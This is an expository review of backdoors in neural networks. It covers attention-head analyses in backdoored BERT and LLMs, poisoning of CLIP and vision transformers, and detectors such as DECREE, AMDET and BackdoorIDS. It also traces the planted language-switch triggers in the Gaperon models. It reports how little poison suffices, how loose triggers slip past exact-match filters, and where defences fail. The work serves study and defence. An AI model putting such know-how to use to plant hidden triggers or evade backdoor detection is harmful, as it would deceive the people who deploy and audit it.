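A large attention weight shows where a head reads from, but later layers may make little use of that head's output. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) cautions that attention weights do not always match the features a model relies on. Lyu therefore estimated how much the model's output changes as each weight grows from zero to its actual value. In the drifting heads of IMDb models, weights on the trigger had an average estimated effect of 0.11 to 0.14, compared with 0.02 or less in clean models. The output is thus sensitive to the concentrated attention, though this evidence is an estimate from gradients.

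Switching the heads off is a more direct test. When Lyu blocked everything passing through the drifting heads, accuracy on triggered texts rose by 22 to 32 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The IMDb backdoors initially succeeded about 97% of the time, so they still worked on roughly two-thirds of triggered texts. In a similar test by Lyu and colleagues on hijacked heads, attack success fell by 27 to 28 points, but clean accuracy also fell by 19 to 22. Some of the drop in attack success may reflect general damage to the classifier, since a two-label classifier reduced to guessing would give the attacker's label only half the time.

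These tests remove a head completely, so they can't separate the effect of its attention pattern from its other effects. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports an experiment that changes only the pattern, by making one head spread its attention evenly over all tokens. In the layers most important to the backdoor, flattening a single head's attention lowered attack success by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. The repair experiments of Jin and colleagues also suggest that the attention pattern matters. Realigning the attention of suspicious heads, with no fine-tuning afterwards, cut the success of the BadNets attack on BERT's sentiment task from 99.7% to 18.4%, although clean accuracy fell to 83.4%. Fine-tuning alone left attack success at 53.4%.

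The opposite intervention, concentrating attention on the trigger, can evidently help a model learn a backdoor. In one test of Lyu's modified attacks, 1% of the training data was poisoned and all the labels were correct, which makes a backdoor hard to learn. Steering heads towards a rare-word trigger raised the attack's success rate on BERT from 22% to 100%.

In larger language models, a small group of attention heads can account for most of a backdoor's effect. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, planted three kinds of backdoor in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. To find which heads pushed the model towards the attacker's output, they ran the model on clean inputs and replaced one head's output at a time with its average output on triggered inputs. Disabling about 3% of the heads reduced attack success by around 90%. They also combined the outputs of these heads into a vector.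 Adding it at one point in the network activated the backdoor on nearly all clean inputs, and subtracting it reduced attack success on triggered inputs to as little as 0.39%.

A LessWrong post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reproduces the results for disabling heads and for the vector in both models but disputes their interpretation. If the backdoor makes a model give a fixed refusal, a refusal in slightly different words counts as a defeated attack under the usual measure, attack success rate. The measure also doesn't show whether the model is still useful on normal inputs. A 90% fall in attack success may therefore overstate how much of the backdoor is gone.

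There is also evidence that the backdoor lies outside attention. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* finds that the most important components are the initial embeddings and the small networks in the early layers that process each position separately. The single-embedding attack of Yang and colleagues provides similar evidence for BERT, because it leaves every attention head's parameters unchanged. If heads in such a model concentrate on the trigger, the altered embedding must be the reason.

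Concentrated attention is therefore best understood as part of how the trigger affects the classifier's output. Blocking this attention weakens many backdoors, but earlier parts of the network may store the rule that recognises the trigger, and the remaining heads may still pass its effect to the output.

### Triggers that are not words

When the trigger is a writing style or sentence structure, there is no single token for a head to concentrate on. Jin and colleagues report that attention is more dispersed when the trigger is a whole sentence, and they use this to explain the uneven results of PURE, an earlier defence. PURE removes heads whose attention from the start token varies little on clean texts, evens out the attention of the remaining heads and fine-tunes the model. In Jin and colleagues' sentiment tests on BERT, PURE reduced attack success to 17% for BadNets but only to 35% for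 Hidden Killer. The type of trigger can't fully explain these results, since PURE left success rates of 15% to 44% for three word-based attacks on the same task in tests by Das and colleagues.

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) tests six ways of choosing which attention heads to remove from BERT without knowing the trigger. The table compares the best one with ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. Attack success is the share of negative reviews that the model labels positive.

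| Trigger | Ordinary fine-tuning | Higher learning rate | Best pruning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 41.7% | 33.4% | 31.7% |
| Writing style | 35.4% | 28.2% | 28.1% |

Removing heads helped about as much as raising the learning rate, which is far simpler to do. The best method also differed between the two triggers, so a defender who did not know the trigger would not know which method to use.

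Steering attention during training also had less effect on style and structural triggers than on a rare word. With 1% of the data poisoned and the labels left correct, steering raised the success rate of Lyu's attack on BERT from 38% to 49% for a style trigger, from 36% to 44% for a structural trigger, and from 22% to 100% for a rare word.

Head similarity is a more reliable signal. It rose slightly more for Hidden Killer than for BadNets, and the repair based on it reduced Hidden Killer's success on BERT to 15.7%, less than half the rate that remained after PURE. Heads can attend to the same tokens even when no single token receives most of the weight. Individual words may still matter, as they did when PICCOLO detected Hidden Killer.

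## Vision transformers and CLIP: backdoors in encoders without fixed labels

A BERT classifier chooses between fixed labels, whereas an encoder outputs only an embedding, which other people then use for their own tasks. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder whose embeddings share a space. It is trained on captioned images with contrastive learning, which raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers the image's similarity to other captions. A photograph of a cat ends up close to the text "a photo of a cat" even though nobody has defined a class of cats.

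Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, describe two ways to build a classifier on such an encoder. One is to fit a linear classifier to the embeddings of labelled images. The other is zero-shot classification, which needs no further training. The user writes a caption for each class, and the classifier picks the caption whose embedding is most similar to the image's.

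If two captions have embeddings e₁ and e₂ of length 1, CLIP gives an image with embedding z the first label when z·(e₁ − e₂) is positive. The decision boundary is flat, and its direction depends on the captions. A user who replaces "a photo of a dog" with "a photo of a fox" moves the boundary without changing any of CLIP's weights. Neural Cleanse examines labels one at a time, so it needs a set of labels, which an encoder on its own does not have.

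### How much poison CLIP needs

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on 3 million captioned images from the web, with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the image encoder. They poisoned the data with images that had a small checkerboard patch and captions about the attacker's chosen class. With 300 of these images, or 0.01% of the data, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time on zero-shot classifiers. Earlier attacks that left the labels correct had needed to poison about 1% of an ordinary classifier's training data. Zero-shot accuracy on clean images did not fall significantly.

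They also tested an attack without a trigger, which aims to change the label of one particular image. Three poisoned examples were enough to do this in 40% of the models.

The backdoor appears in the embeddings. Two unrelated images typically had an embedding similarity of about 0.1, and adding the patch to both images raised it to 0.78. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes such attacks as changing the geometry of the representation rather than only the output boundaries. The effect on a user still depends on the classifier. Carlini and Terzis found that a zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable when a linear classifier on the same encoder was not.

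The scaling laws for small models predict that a fixed number of poisoned examples needs a stronger trigger as clean data grows. The CLIP experiments used the same patch as the dataset grew from 50,000 to 3 million images. With 300 poisoned examples, triggered images remained about equally similar to one another across that range. With 75, the effect weakened once the dataset exceeded a million images. Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, sometimes worked with 5 million and worked consistently with 30 million.

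### Scanning an encoder without labels

A defender could build a classifier on a suspect encoder and scan that instead. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, using an image encoder whose backdoor gave triggered images nearly the same embedding as a picture of the digit 1. On a classifier of house numbers, which has a label for that digit, Neural Cleanse produced an anomaly index of 2.18, just above its detection threshold of 2. On classifiers of everyday objects and traffic signs, the index was 1.23 and 1.49, so the scan missed the backdoor. A defender would have to guess the attacker's target to know which classifier to build.

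Their own method, DECREE, searches for a region of the embedding space where triggered images cluster. The table gives the average cosine similarity among 1,024 images.

| Encoder | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

DECREE uses a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, but searches for the smallest mask that makes the embeddings of different images similar to one another. An unusually small mask suggests a backdoor. The target can be any point in the embedding space, so the defender needs no labels. Feng and colleagues designed the method for image encoders. It assumes a fixed trigger that works on almost any image, which is also one of the main assumptions of the older boundary tests.

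### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

CLIP's image encoder can be a convolutional network or a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into an embedding that attention heads process as they would a word's embedding. Many versions add a class token, which collects information from the patches and provides the final vector.

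Early studies compared how easily backdoors can be planted in vision transformers and convolutional networks. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned both kinds of network on three poisoned datasets. *BadNets* patches succeeded 96% to 98% of the time on a standard vision transformer and 94% to 97% of the time on the convolutional ResNet-18. The image-warping attack WaNet succeeded more than 99% of the time on both. *You Are Catching My Attention* (2023) found that vision transformers seemed more vulnerable to patches than to triggers blended into the image.

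*A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2024) found larger differences on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The study used 600 poisoned images, about 0.05% of the data, and averaged the results of three attacks.

| Network | Type | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | transformer | 59.9% | 82.1% |
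| ViT-Base | transformer | 57.6% | 79.5% |
| VGG16 | convolutional | 43.6% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 39.8% | 73.6% |
| ResMLP | no attention or convolutions | 26.0% | 76.1% |

To isolate the effect of attention, they replaced the attention layers in a smaller vision transformer with ResMLP's layers, which mix patches using the same weights for every image. Average attack success fell from 50.9% to 37.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 78.2% to 72.7%. They suggest that a few trigger patches can dominate the result more easily when attention can adjust to the input.

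In all these ImageNet attacks, only the final linear layer was trained on the poisoned data, so the experiment falls in the linear regime. The ranking could change if the whole network were trained on that data.

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied models whose internal features had adapted to the poison. They ran pairs of images with and without the trigger through each model and averaged the differences between the internal vectors to get a single direction r for the backdoor. They then replaced every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r rᵀW, so that none of them could write along r. Across 33 models, average attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The main exception was a trigger pattern blended into CIFAR-100 images.

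This calculation requires the trigger, so it is more useful for explaining a backdoor than for protecting users from one. It also showed that faint, distributed triggers such as WaNet reached the class token in earlier layers than fixed patches did. Karayalçin and colleagues used this difference to build a test that examines only the weights. The test easily detected WaNet and BPP but failed on patch triggers. Existing defences based on unusual attention work well only for patches.

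### Blocking, dropping and shuffling patches

A patch trigger can be easier to locate in a transformer than in a convolutional network. Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, combined attention weights with gradients to map which parts of an image most influenced the answer. They covered the map's highest point with a black square. Attack success on ViT-Base fell from 61.4% to 16.4%, and overall accuracy fell from 79.0% to 76.9%. On ResNet-50, attack success rose slightly, from 34.8% to 37.2%, because the square usually missed the trigger.

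The supplement to the 2024 paper reports an overlap between the square and the trigger of 0.47 for ViT-Base and 0.04 for ResNet-50, on a scale from 0 to 1. The mapping method differed between the two kinds of network, which may explain some of the gap. The defence also assumes that the defender knows roughly how large the trigger is.

Doan and colleagues detected triggered images without locating the trigger. They ran each incoming image through the model several times with random patches missing, and several times with its patches in a random order. Vision transformers usually keep the right label for a clean image when some patches are missing, but a small trigger stops working if the patches containing it are dropped. Many label changes after dropping therefore suggest a patch trigger. Shuffling usually changes the label of a clean image, but a trigger spread over the whole image usually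 still works, so very few label changes after shuffling suggest a blended trigger.

Repetition matters because one trial can easily miss the trigger. If the trigger fills one square in an 8-by-8 grid and each trial removes six squares, a trial has a 6/64 chance, or about 9%, of removing the trigger. The chance that at least one of 20 trials removes it is about 86%.

The defender sets the thresholds using clean images. The table shows the percentage of triggered images the method flagged, then the percentage of clean images it flagged. The ReFool attack blends a reflection into the image.

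| Dataset | ViT, BadNets | ResNet-18, BadNets | ViT, ReFool | ResNet-18, ReFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90 / 0.5 | 89 / 11 | 90 / 17 | 49 / 11 |
| GTSRB | 95 / 1.2 | 94 / 10 | 84 / 4 | 80 / 3 |
| TinyImageNet | 96 / 35 | 99 / 44 | 91 / 12 | 12 / 4 |

The paper states that the false alarm rate on transformers stays below 3% for BadNets, but its results show 35% on TinyImageNet, which has more classes and harder images. The method also counts label changes, so it needs a finished classifier.

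### Feature assimilation in text encoders

Attackers can also backdoor CLIP's text encoder, which many image generators use to interpret prompts. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares how clean and backdoored text encoders process the prompt "zzzz a man with glasses", where "zzzz" is the trigger. Most attention goes to the start token in the clean encoder but to "zzzz" in the backdoored one, much as attention concentrates on the trigger in backdoored BERT classifiers.

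The final vectors of the tokens also become alike, which they call feature assimilation. They measure it by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens in a text:

Sim = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where N is the number of tokens and xᵢ is the final vector of token i. The sum includes each token's similarity to itself, which is always 1. In a four-token text where every pair of different tokens has a similarity of 0.2, Sim is (4 + 12 × 0.2)/16 = 0.4. Feature assimilation means that Sim is almost always higher for a text with the trigger than for one without it.

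They measured Sim for 375 triggered and 375 ordinary texts in CLIP and two related models, SigLIP and LongCLIP. Triggered texts typically scored around 0.8, and their scores were clearly separate from those of ordinary texts. During backdoor training, Sim rose at almost the same time as attention moved from the start token to the trigger.

Concentrated attention could make tokens alike. For example, if two tokens each have 90% of their attention on the trigger and 10% on themselves, and the three value vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, the cosine similarity of the two outputs is 0.9²/(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 0.99. With an even split, it would be 0.5.

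Clean encoders also concentrate attention, but on the start token. According to *Assimilation Matters*, the other words still matter because the start token contributes a relatively short vector. If that vector were a tenth as long in the example, the similarity would be only about 0.45. The paper's proof assumes this difference in length and assumes that attention is more concentrated in triggered texts. It shows that these two conditions lead to assimilation, but it doesn't show that backdoor training must produce them.

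### Searching for the backdoor with AMDET

AMDET, the detector built on this finding, inserts a vector v after the start token in thousands of ordinary texts and adjusts v by gradient descent. Unlike PICCOLO, it does not search for real words, because detection only requires determining whether some vector activates a backdoor, and one vector can stand in for a trigger of several tokens.

The search has three aims:

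- make the tokens in each text similar to one another
- make the encoder's output differ from its output for the original text
- make the output differ from that of an "anchor", an official or earlier version of the model that the defender presumes to be clean.

The first two aims are not enough, because the search also succeeds on OpenAI's original CLIP. When the prompt included the resulting vector, an image generator produced nearly identical pictures regardless of the other words. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call this a natural backdoor because nobody planted it.

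To separate natural backdoors from planted ones, AMDET examines how the search's error changes around v. In backdoored models, v tends to lie at the bottom of a smooth bowl, while the surface in clean models is irregular. AMDET calculates the error on a two-dimensional grid and finds two curvature values at each point. A bowl such as x² + y² has two positive values, and a saddle such as x² − y² has one positive and one negative. AMDET flags a model if all these conditions hold:

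1. At least 99% of test texts have a Sim above 0.8.
2. In at least 95% of them, the new output has a negative cosine similarity to the original output.
3. At least 80% of the curvature values are positive.

The main test covered 1,800 backdoored models, with triggers of 1 to 15 tokens, and 1,800 models fine-tuned on clean data. The backdoors linked each trigger to a target text or a target image. Precision is the share of flagged models that had a backdoor, and recall is the share of backdoored models that AMDET flagged.

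| Base model | Target | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | text | 87.3% | 91.7% |
| CLIP | image | 87.7% | 90.7% |
| LongCLIP | text | 88.3% | 98.0% |
| LongCLIP | image | 87.9% | 94.7% |
| SigLIP | text | 100% | 79.7% |
| SigLIP | image | 100% | 78.7% |

The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 89.9%, and a scan took between five and six minutes. Precision looks high partly because half the models had backdoors. The first row implies that AMDET flagged about 13% of clean CLIP models. If only one model in 100 had a backdoor, about one in 15 flagged models would actually have one.

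In a separate test, recall fell to zero without the anchor, so a defender whose anchor already contains the same backdoor would probably miss it. When an attacker trained the encoder to make its tokens less alike, recall stayed at 96% or higher, although the false alarm rate was not reported. With several triggers in one model, recall was about 80%. All the triggers were fixed strings of tokens, so the results do not extend to triggers based on writing style.

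### BackdoorIDS and the jump in an image's embedding

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks incoming images instead of the encoder. It gradually covers more of an image and tracks the embedding. If the image contains a trigger, covering other parts should hardly change the embedding, because the trigger determines most of it. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the embedding should change abruptly. A clean image's embedding should change more gradually.

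BackdoorIDS works in four steps:

1. Divide the image into a 16-by-16 grid and mask the 256 squares one at a time in random order.
2. Record the embedding after each step, using only the first three-quarters of the sequence, since even clean images change abruptly when little is left.
3. Calculate the average cosine distance between the first five embeddings and multiply it by a scaling factor, s, to get a radius.
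4. Group the embeddings with DBSCAN, an algorithm that links points lying within this radius of one another in dense regions. Flag the image if there is more than one group.

Suppose the first five embeddings of a triggered image are 0.001 apart on average. If s is 50, the radius is 0.05, so a later jump of 0.3 splits the sequence. If the first five embeddings of a clean image are 0.005 apart on average, the radius is 0.25, which is wide enough to link a series of small changes.

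Huang and colleagues tested five encoders, including one in LLaVA-1.5, which combines a CLIP image encoder with a language model. They call the two phases "attention hijacking" and "attention restoration", but two of the encoders, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, have no attention heads. The detector uses only embeddings. In the table, every flagged clean image counts as an error in the accuracy after the defence.

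| Attack | Encoder | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% | 79.1% | 65.7% |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 75.0% | 56.0% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 95.8% | 25.8% | 61.4% | 46.9% |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% | 23.8% | 85.3 (caption score) | 68.7 (caption score) |

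In the same tests, patch dropping and shuffling caught 83% of triggered images for the CLIP vision transformer, but only 63% for CLIP's ResNet-50 and 41% for LLaVA-1.5. This method also flagged slightly more clean images in every case.

False alarms are the main drawback of BackdoorIDS. Only 5% of the test images had triggers, so for the CLIP vision transformer about five out of six flagged images were clean. An 8-by-8 grid reduced the false alarm rate for this model from 25.8% to 6.7%, but it also lowered the detection rate from 95.8% to 86.4%. This grid may be better for a service whose users rarely send triggered images.

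BackdoorIDS was weakest against Drupe, an attack designed to make the embeddings of triggered and clean images harder to tell apart. It missed 109 of 632 triggered images, but only 49% of the missed images produced the attacker's label, so the trigger did not work in the rest. The method failed more clearly under heavy JPEG compression, where it could no longer recognise backdoors in the CLIP vision transformer at quality settings below 40.

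Choosing the scaling factor also requires some knowledge of the encoder. Huang and colleagues chose 5 for the small ResNets and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 by experiment. A larger value leads to fewer false alarms but more missed triggers.

### What each defender needs

| Method | What it checks | Access to the model | Data and other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image blocking | each image | weights, to compute gradients and attention | approximate trigger size |
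| Patch dropping and shuffling | each image | predicted labels | fewer than 1,000 clean images |
| DECREE | image encoder | weights | a small set of images |
| AMDET | text encoder | weights | about 4,000 public or synthetic texts and a presumed-clean anchor |
| BackdoorIDS | each image | embeddings | a suitable scaling factor |

A company that downloads CLIP can run DECREE and AMDET before using it, and would need both to cover CLIP's two encoders. A customer who can only send images to someone else's encoder and receive embeddings could still use BackdoorIDS, which needs about 190 extra encoder runs per image. On a single graphics card, those runs took about 0.2 seconds for CLIP and 3.2 seconds for LLaVA-1.5.

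## The Gaperon language models: tracing a harmless trigger through the network

In a text-generating model, a backdoor can change a whole passage instead of a single label or embedding. Researchers can trace such a backdoor most easily when they know the trigger and the output it causes is harmless and easy to measure. A French research group has published language models, called Gaperon, with backdoors of this kind.

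### A backdoor planted in pretraining

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The team, at the research institute Inria, trained them on 2 to 4 trillion tokens and released the models, data and code. It also deliberately poisoned the pretraining data. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

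Each poisoned example was an English passage that switched to another language immediately after the trigger. The UK AI Security Institute supplied the examples, and the team scattered 25,600 per trigger through the training data, using each one once. By the paper's count, the triggers made up at most 0.00005% of the training tokens. The table shows how often the trigger changed the language in a test on 1,000 newer English documents.

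| Model | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The larger models switched more reliably, but size may not be the only reason. The 24-billion-parameter model was trained on less text than the 8-billion-parameter one, so triggers made up twice as large a share of its data.

Few other public models have a working backdoor learned in pretraining. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) also tried Apertus, an open model family whose training data contained a trigger meant to make the model answer in German. The trigger did not work reliably in early tests, possibly because the data included only 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice.

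A language switch has advantages for research. Software can identify a text's language automatically, whereas judging whether an answer is harmful is much less precise. Training a model to give harmful answers to a trigger can also make it behave worse when the trigger is absent. The disadvantage is that Gaperon could already write French, so its backdoor only has to redirect an ordinary ability. A backdoor that overrides safety training might work differently.

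### Measuring how much each component matters

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. The model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, each with 32 attention heads and an MLP, the small network that processes each position separately. The nine-token trigger comes at the end of an English prompt, so the model predicts the next token from the position of the last trigger token.

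The output measure is the average score of a set of French tokens minus the average score of a set of English tokens. With the trigger, the median difference was about 5.5, which makes a typical French token in the set roughly 245 times as likely as a typical English one. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger's embeddings with random noise, the difference fell to about −0.9.

They then used activation patching to copy one component's activation at a time from the intact run into the corrupted one, and expressed the effect as a recovery percentage:

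recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_triggered − D_corrupted) × 100,

where D is the French-English difference in each run. If copying in one component raises the difference from −0.9 to 3.1, recovery is 4.0/6.4, or 62.5%. A component with no effect gives 0%, and one that restores the whole switch gives 100%.

| Activation copied from the triggered run | Recovery |
|---|---|
| All nine trigger positions, layer 0 | about 100% |
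| Last position only, layer 3 | about 1% |
| Most influential single head in layers 3 to 6 | 2–3% |
| Ten most influential heads in those layers, together | 20–25% |
| All attention in layer 17 | 22% |
| MLP in layer 31 | 62–63% |

These percentages come from separate experiments, so they need not add up to 100. They also don't show where the model stores the backdoor, because the output of the last MLP in a triggered run already reflects what earlier layers did with the trigger. Copying that output also transfers the effects of those layers.

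### Combining nine tokens at one position

At the start of the network, the vector at the last position contains nothing about the other eight trigger tokens. Attention heads gather this information, mainly in layers 3 to 7. Copying in the last position's vector has almost no effect at layer 3, but recovery rises steeply around layers 4 and 5.

Many heads contribute a little. When Kulumba and colleagues restored heads one at a time, none of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 recovered more than about 3% of the effect. Yu and colleagues removed most of the attack in the models they backdoored by disabling about 3% of the heads, but they disabled those heads as a group. Because the methods differ, the results do not establish that backdoors from pretraining are more spread out than those in Yu and colleagues' models.

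The timing of this step is less certain than it appears in the table. Random noise made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or other broken text in six of ten test cases. Kulumba and colleagues therefore repeated some measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. Recovery at layers 7, 15 and 31 changed by no more than about 3 percentage points, but at layer 3 it rose from 1% to 47%. They argue that noise at the trigger's other positions disrupts the heads in later layers, so the restored vector has less effect. If so, nearly half the signal may reach the last position by layer 3.

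### The word-order test

Kulumba and colleagues also put the three trigger words in every possible order, keeping the tokens inside each word unchanged. The letters below stand for the words in their original order.

| Word order | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A B C | 98.9% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

Five of the six orders work at least 96% of the time, and even the full reversal usually works. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries has a much larger effect. Only 12% of shuffled prompts favoured French on the output measure, compared with 98% of prompts with the intact trigger.

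Kulumba and colleagues suggest that some heads first assemble each word from its tokens, which must be in the right order, and others then add the three words' vectors together at the last position. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the words can change places. They suspect that full reversal puts the words in positions where later heads don't usually attend. This account fits the results, but they did not identify which heads assemble which word.

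The backdoor that Fogel and colleagues planted in a lookup table was far stricter than Gaperon's and almost never worked with its tokens reversed. In Gaperon, a filter that blocked only the exact trigger would miss several working versions. Microsoft researchers have found similarly loose triggers in other language models.

### Middle layers where probes detect English

Between layers 8 and 30, the trigger's effect depends on the vector at the last position. Kulumba and colleagues replaced that vector with the one from the corrupted run, one layer at a time. When the corruption was common words, this removed about 95% of the French signal at the layers they tested. When it was random noise, the replacement removed more than 100% at every layer, meaning that the model favoured English more strongly than in the corrupted run.

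They call the last position a bottleneck. This is unsurprising in the final layers, since the model always predicts the next token from that position. It is more informative in the middle layers, where later heads could in principle attend to the trigger tokens again and repair the damage. Some of this does seem to happen, since blocking attention to the trigger positions had a clear effect at layer 17, and that layer's attention accounted for 22% recovery. But the figure varied widely between prompts, and switching off layer 17's attention did not reliably stop the trigger from working.

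To follow the signal, Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer on 30 sentence pairs to distinguish French from English. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer. For triggered prompts, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and late layers, especially from about layer 17 to layer 26. The probability returned to nearly 1 only at the end of the network.

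The MLP in layer 31 then turns the signal into high scores for French tokens. Corrupting the last position there stops the switch, but it can also make the model write nonsense, so it isn't a usable repair.

### Attention heads shared with ordinary French

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether the backdoor uses its own attention heads or the ones that normally control the output language. They studied all three sizes of Gaperon using 1,000 English passages and their translations into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

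They identified two sets of heads by activation patching:

- **Trigger heads.** They compared English passages followed by the real trigger with the same passages followed by one of ten fake Latin triggers. The fake triggers had the same number of tokens in each word. A head ranked highly if copying in its average output from the real-trigger runs made the first word of a French or German continuation more likely.
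- **Language heads.** They compared passages in the target language with English passages, using no triggers. A head ranked highly if its average output from the target-language passages made a continuation in that language more likely.

They then compared the top ten heads in each set using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of ten that share five heads contain 15 different heads, so their index is 5/15, or about 0.33.

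Across the three models and both triggers, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. In the 8-billion model it was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German. Two random sets of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average, for an expected index below 0.01. Many of the same heads also responded to Italian and Spanish passages, although neither language has a trigger, so these heads are probably a normal part of how the model handles languages.

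Despite this overlap, the French backdoor may not need the shared heads. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled them, the models became worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and after ordinary German. Disabling them made almost no difference for French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave those models other ways to produce it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the most influential shared head gave only moderately similar outputs for the French trigger and ordinary French (cosine similarity 0.37).

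### How the trigger can use language heads without looking French

A trigger can use language heads and still go undetected by language probes if the heads act at different depths from those where the probes miss it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that most clearly serve both the trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, while the probes classify triggered prompts as English most consistently up to about layer 26. This explanation is incomplete, because Kulumba and colleagues found that attention made a notable contribution in the middle and late layers only in layer 17. One of the trigger heads that Lasnier and colleagues found for both languages is also in layer 17.

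Even within one layer, a vector can carry a signal that a language probe does not measure. Suppose the vector has only two coordinates. The first, a, represents the language of the text so far, and the second, b, is zero unless the trigger is present. A probe trained on ordinary French and English learns to use only a, because b never varies in its training data. If the final layers respond to a + b, the trigger can affect them through b without changing the probe's reading.

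| Input | a | b | Probe score (a) | Output score (a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | −2 | 0 | −2, English | −2, English |
| French text | 2 | 0 | 2, French | 2, French |
| English text with trigger | −2 | 5 | −2, English | 3, French |

In ordinary French sentences, the text so far and the next word are both French, so training on them cannot teach a probe to separate the two. The same situation arose in the stop-sign example, where clean signs contained no yellow. The probe is right about the triggered prompt, since nearly all of the prompt's text is English.

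In their abstract, Kulumba and colleagues describe the trigger signal as orthogonal (at a right angle) to the model's language direction, like b and a in the example, but their measurements do not firmly establish this. They estimated a language direction at each layer by subtracting the vector of an English sentence from that of its French translation and averaging over 30 pairs. The differences pointed in closely similar directions only in layers 0 to 5. Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge that layers 16 to 29 had no stable language direction for the trigger signal to be orthogonal to. They therefore rely mainly on the patching experiments.

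The probes have a related weakness, because each had to separate just 60 sentences using vectors of 4,096 numbers. With so few examples in so many dimensions, many flat boundaries fit the data perfectly, and training picks only one. That boundary's failure on triggered prompts does not mean that every linear probe would fail.

### Features that detect the trigger and features that control it

Antoun and colleagues looked for the trigger signal with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector x as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

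x ≈ c + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Here c is a constant vector, each d is a dictionary entry called a feature, and each h is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. The dictionaries for the 8-billion-parameter model had 32,768 or 131,072 features. Training favors accurate reconstructions that use few active features, so a rare pattern such as a trigger may get its own feature.

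To find trigger features, Antoun and colleagues compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 translation requests and 100,000 samples of training data without triggers. A feature active on both triggered prompts and translation requests might only represent French. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else.

They then used ablation and steering to test whether the best-scoring features affected the output. Ablation sets the selected features to zero on triggered prompts, and steering adds a feature's vector to prompts without a trigger. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, from autoencoders whose training data contained extra examples of the triggers. The values in a row can come from different autoencoders.

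| Trigger | Vectors analysed | F1 | Prompts switched by steering | Fall in switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

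Features of all three kinds of vector can detect the trigger almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream have much control over the language. This is probably because removing the trigger signal from one layer's attention output leaves in place what earlier layers added to the residual stream.

In the best French experiment, ablation reduced the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and 89% then continued in English. This ablation is more precise than corrupting the whole last position. The experiment used 100 prompts and measured only the language of the continuations, so it doesn't show whether their quality suffered.

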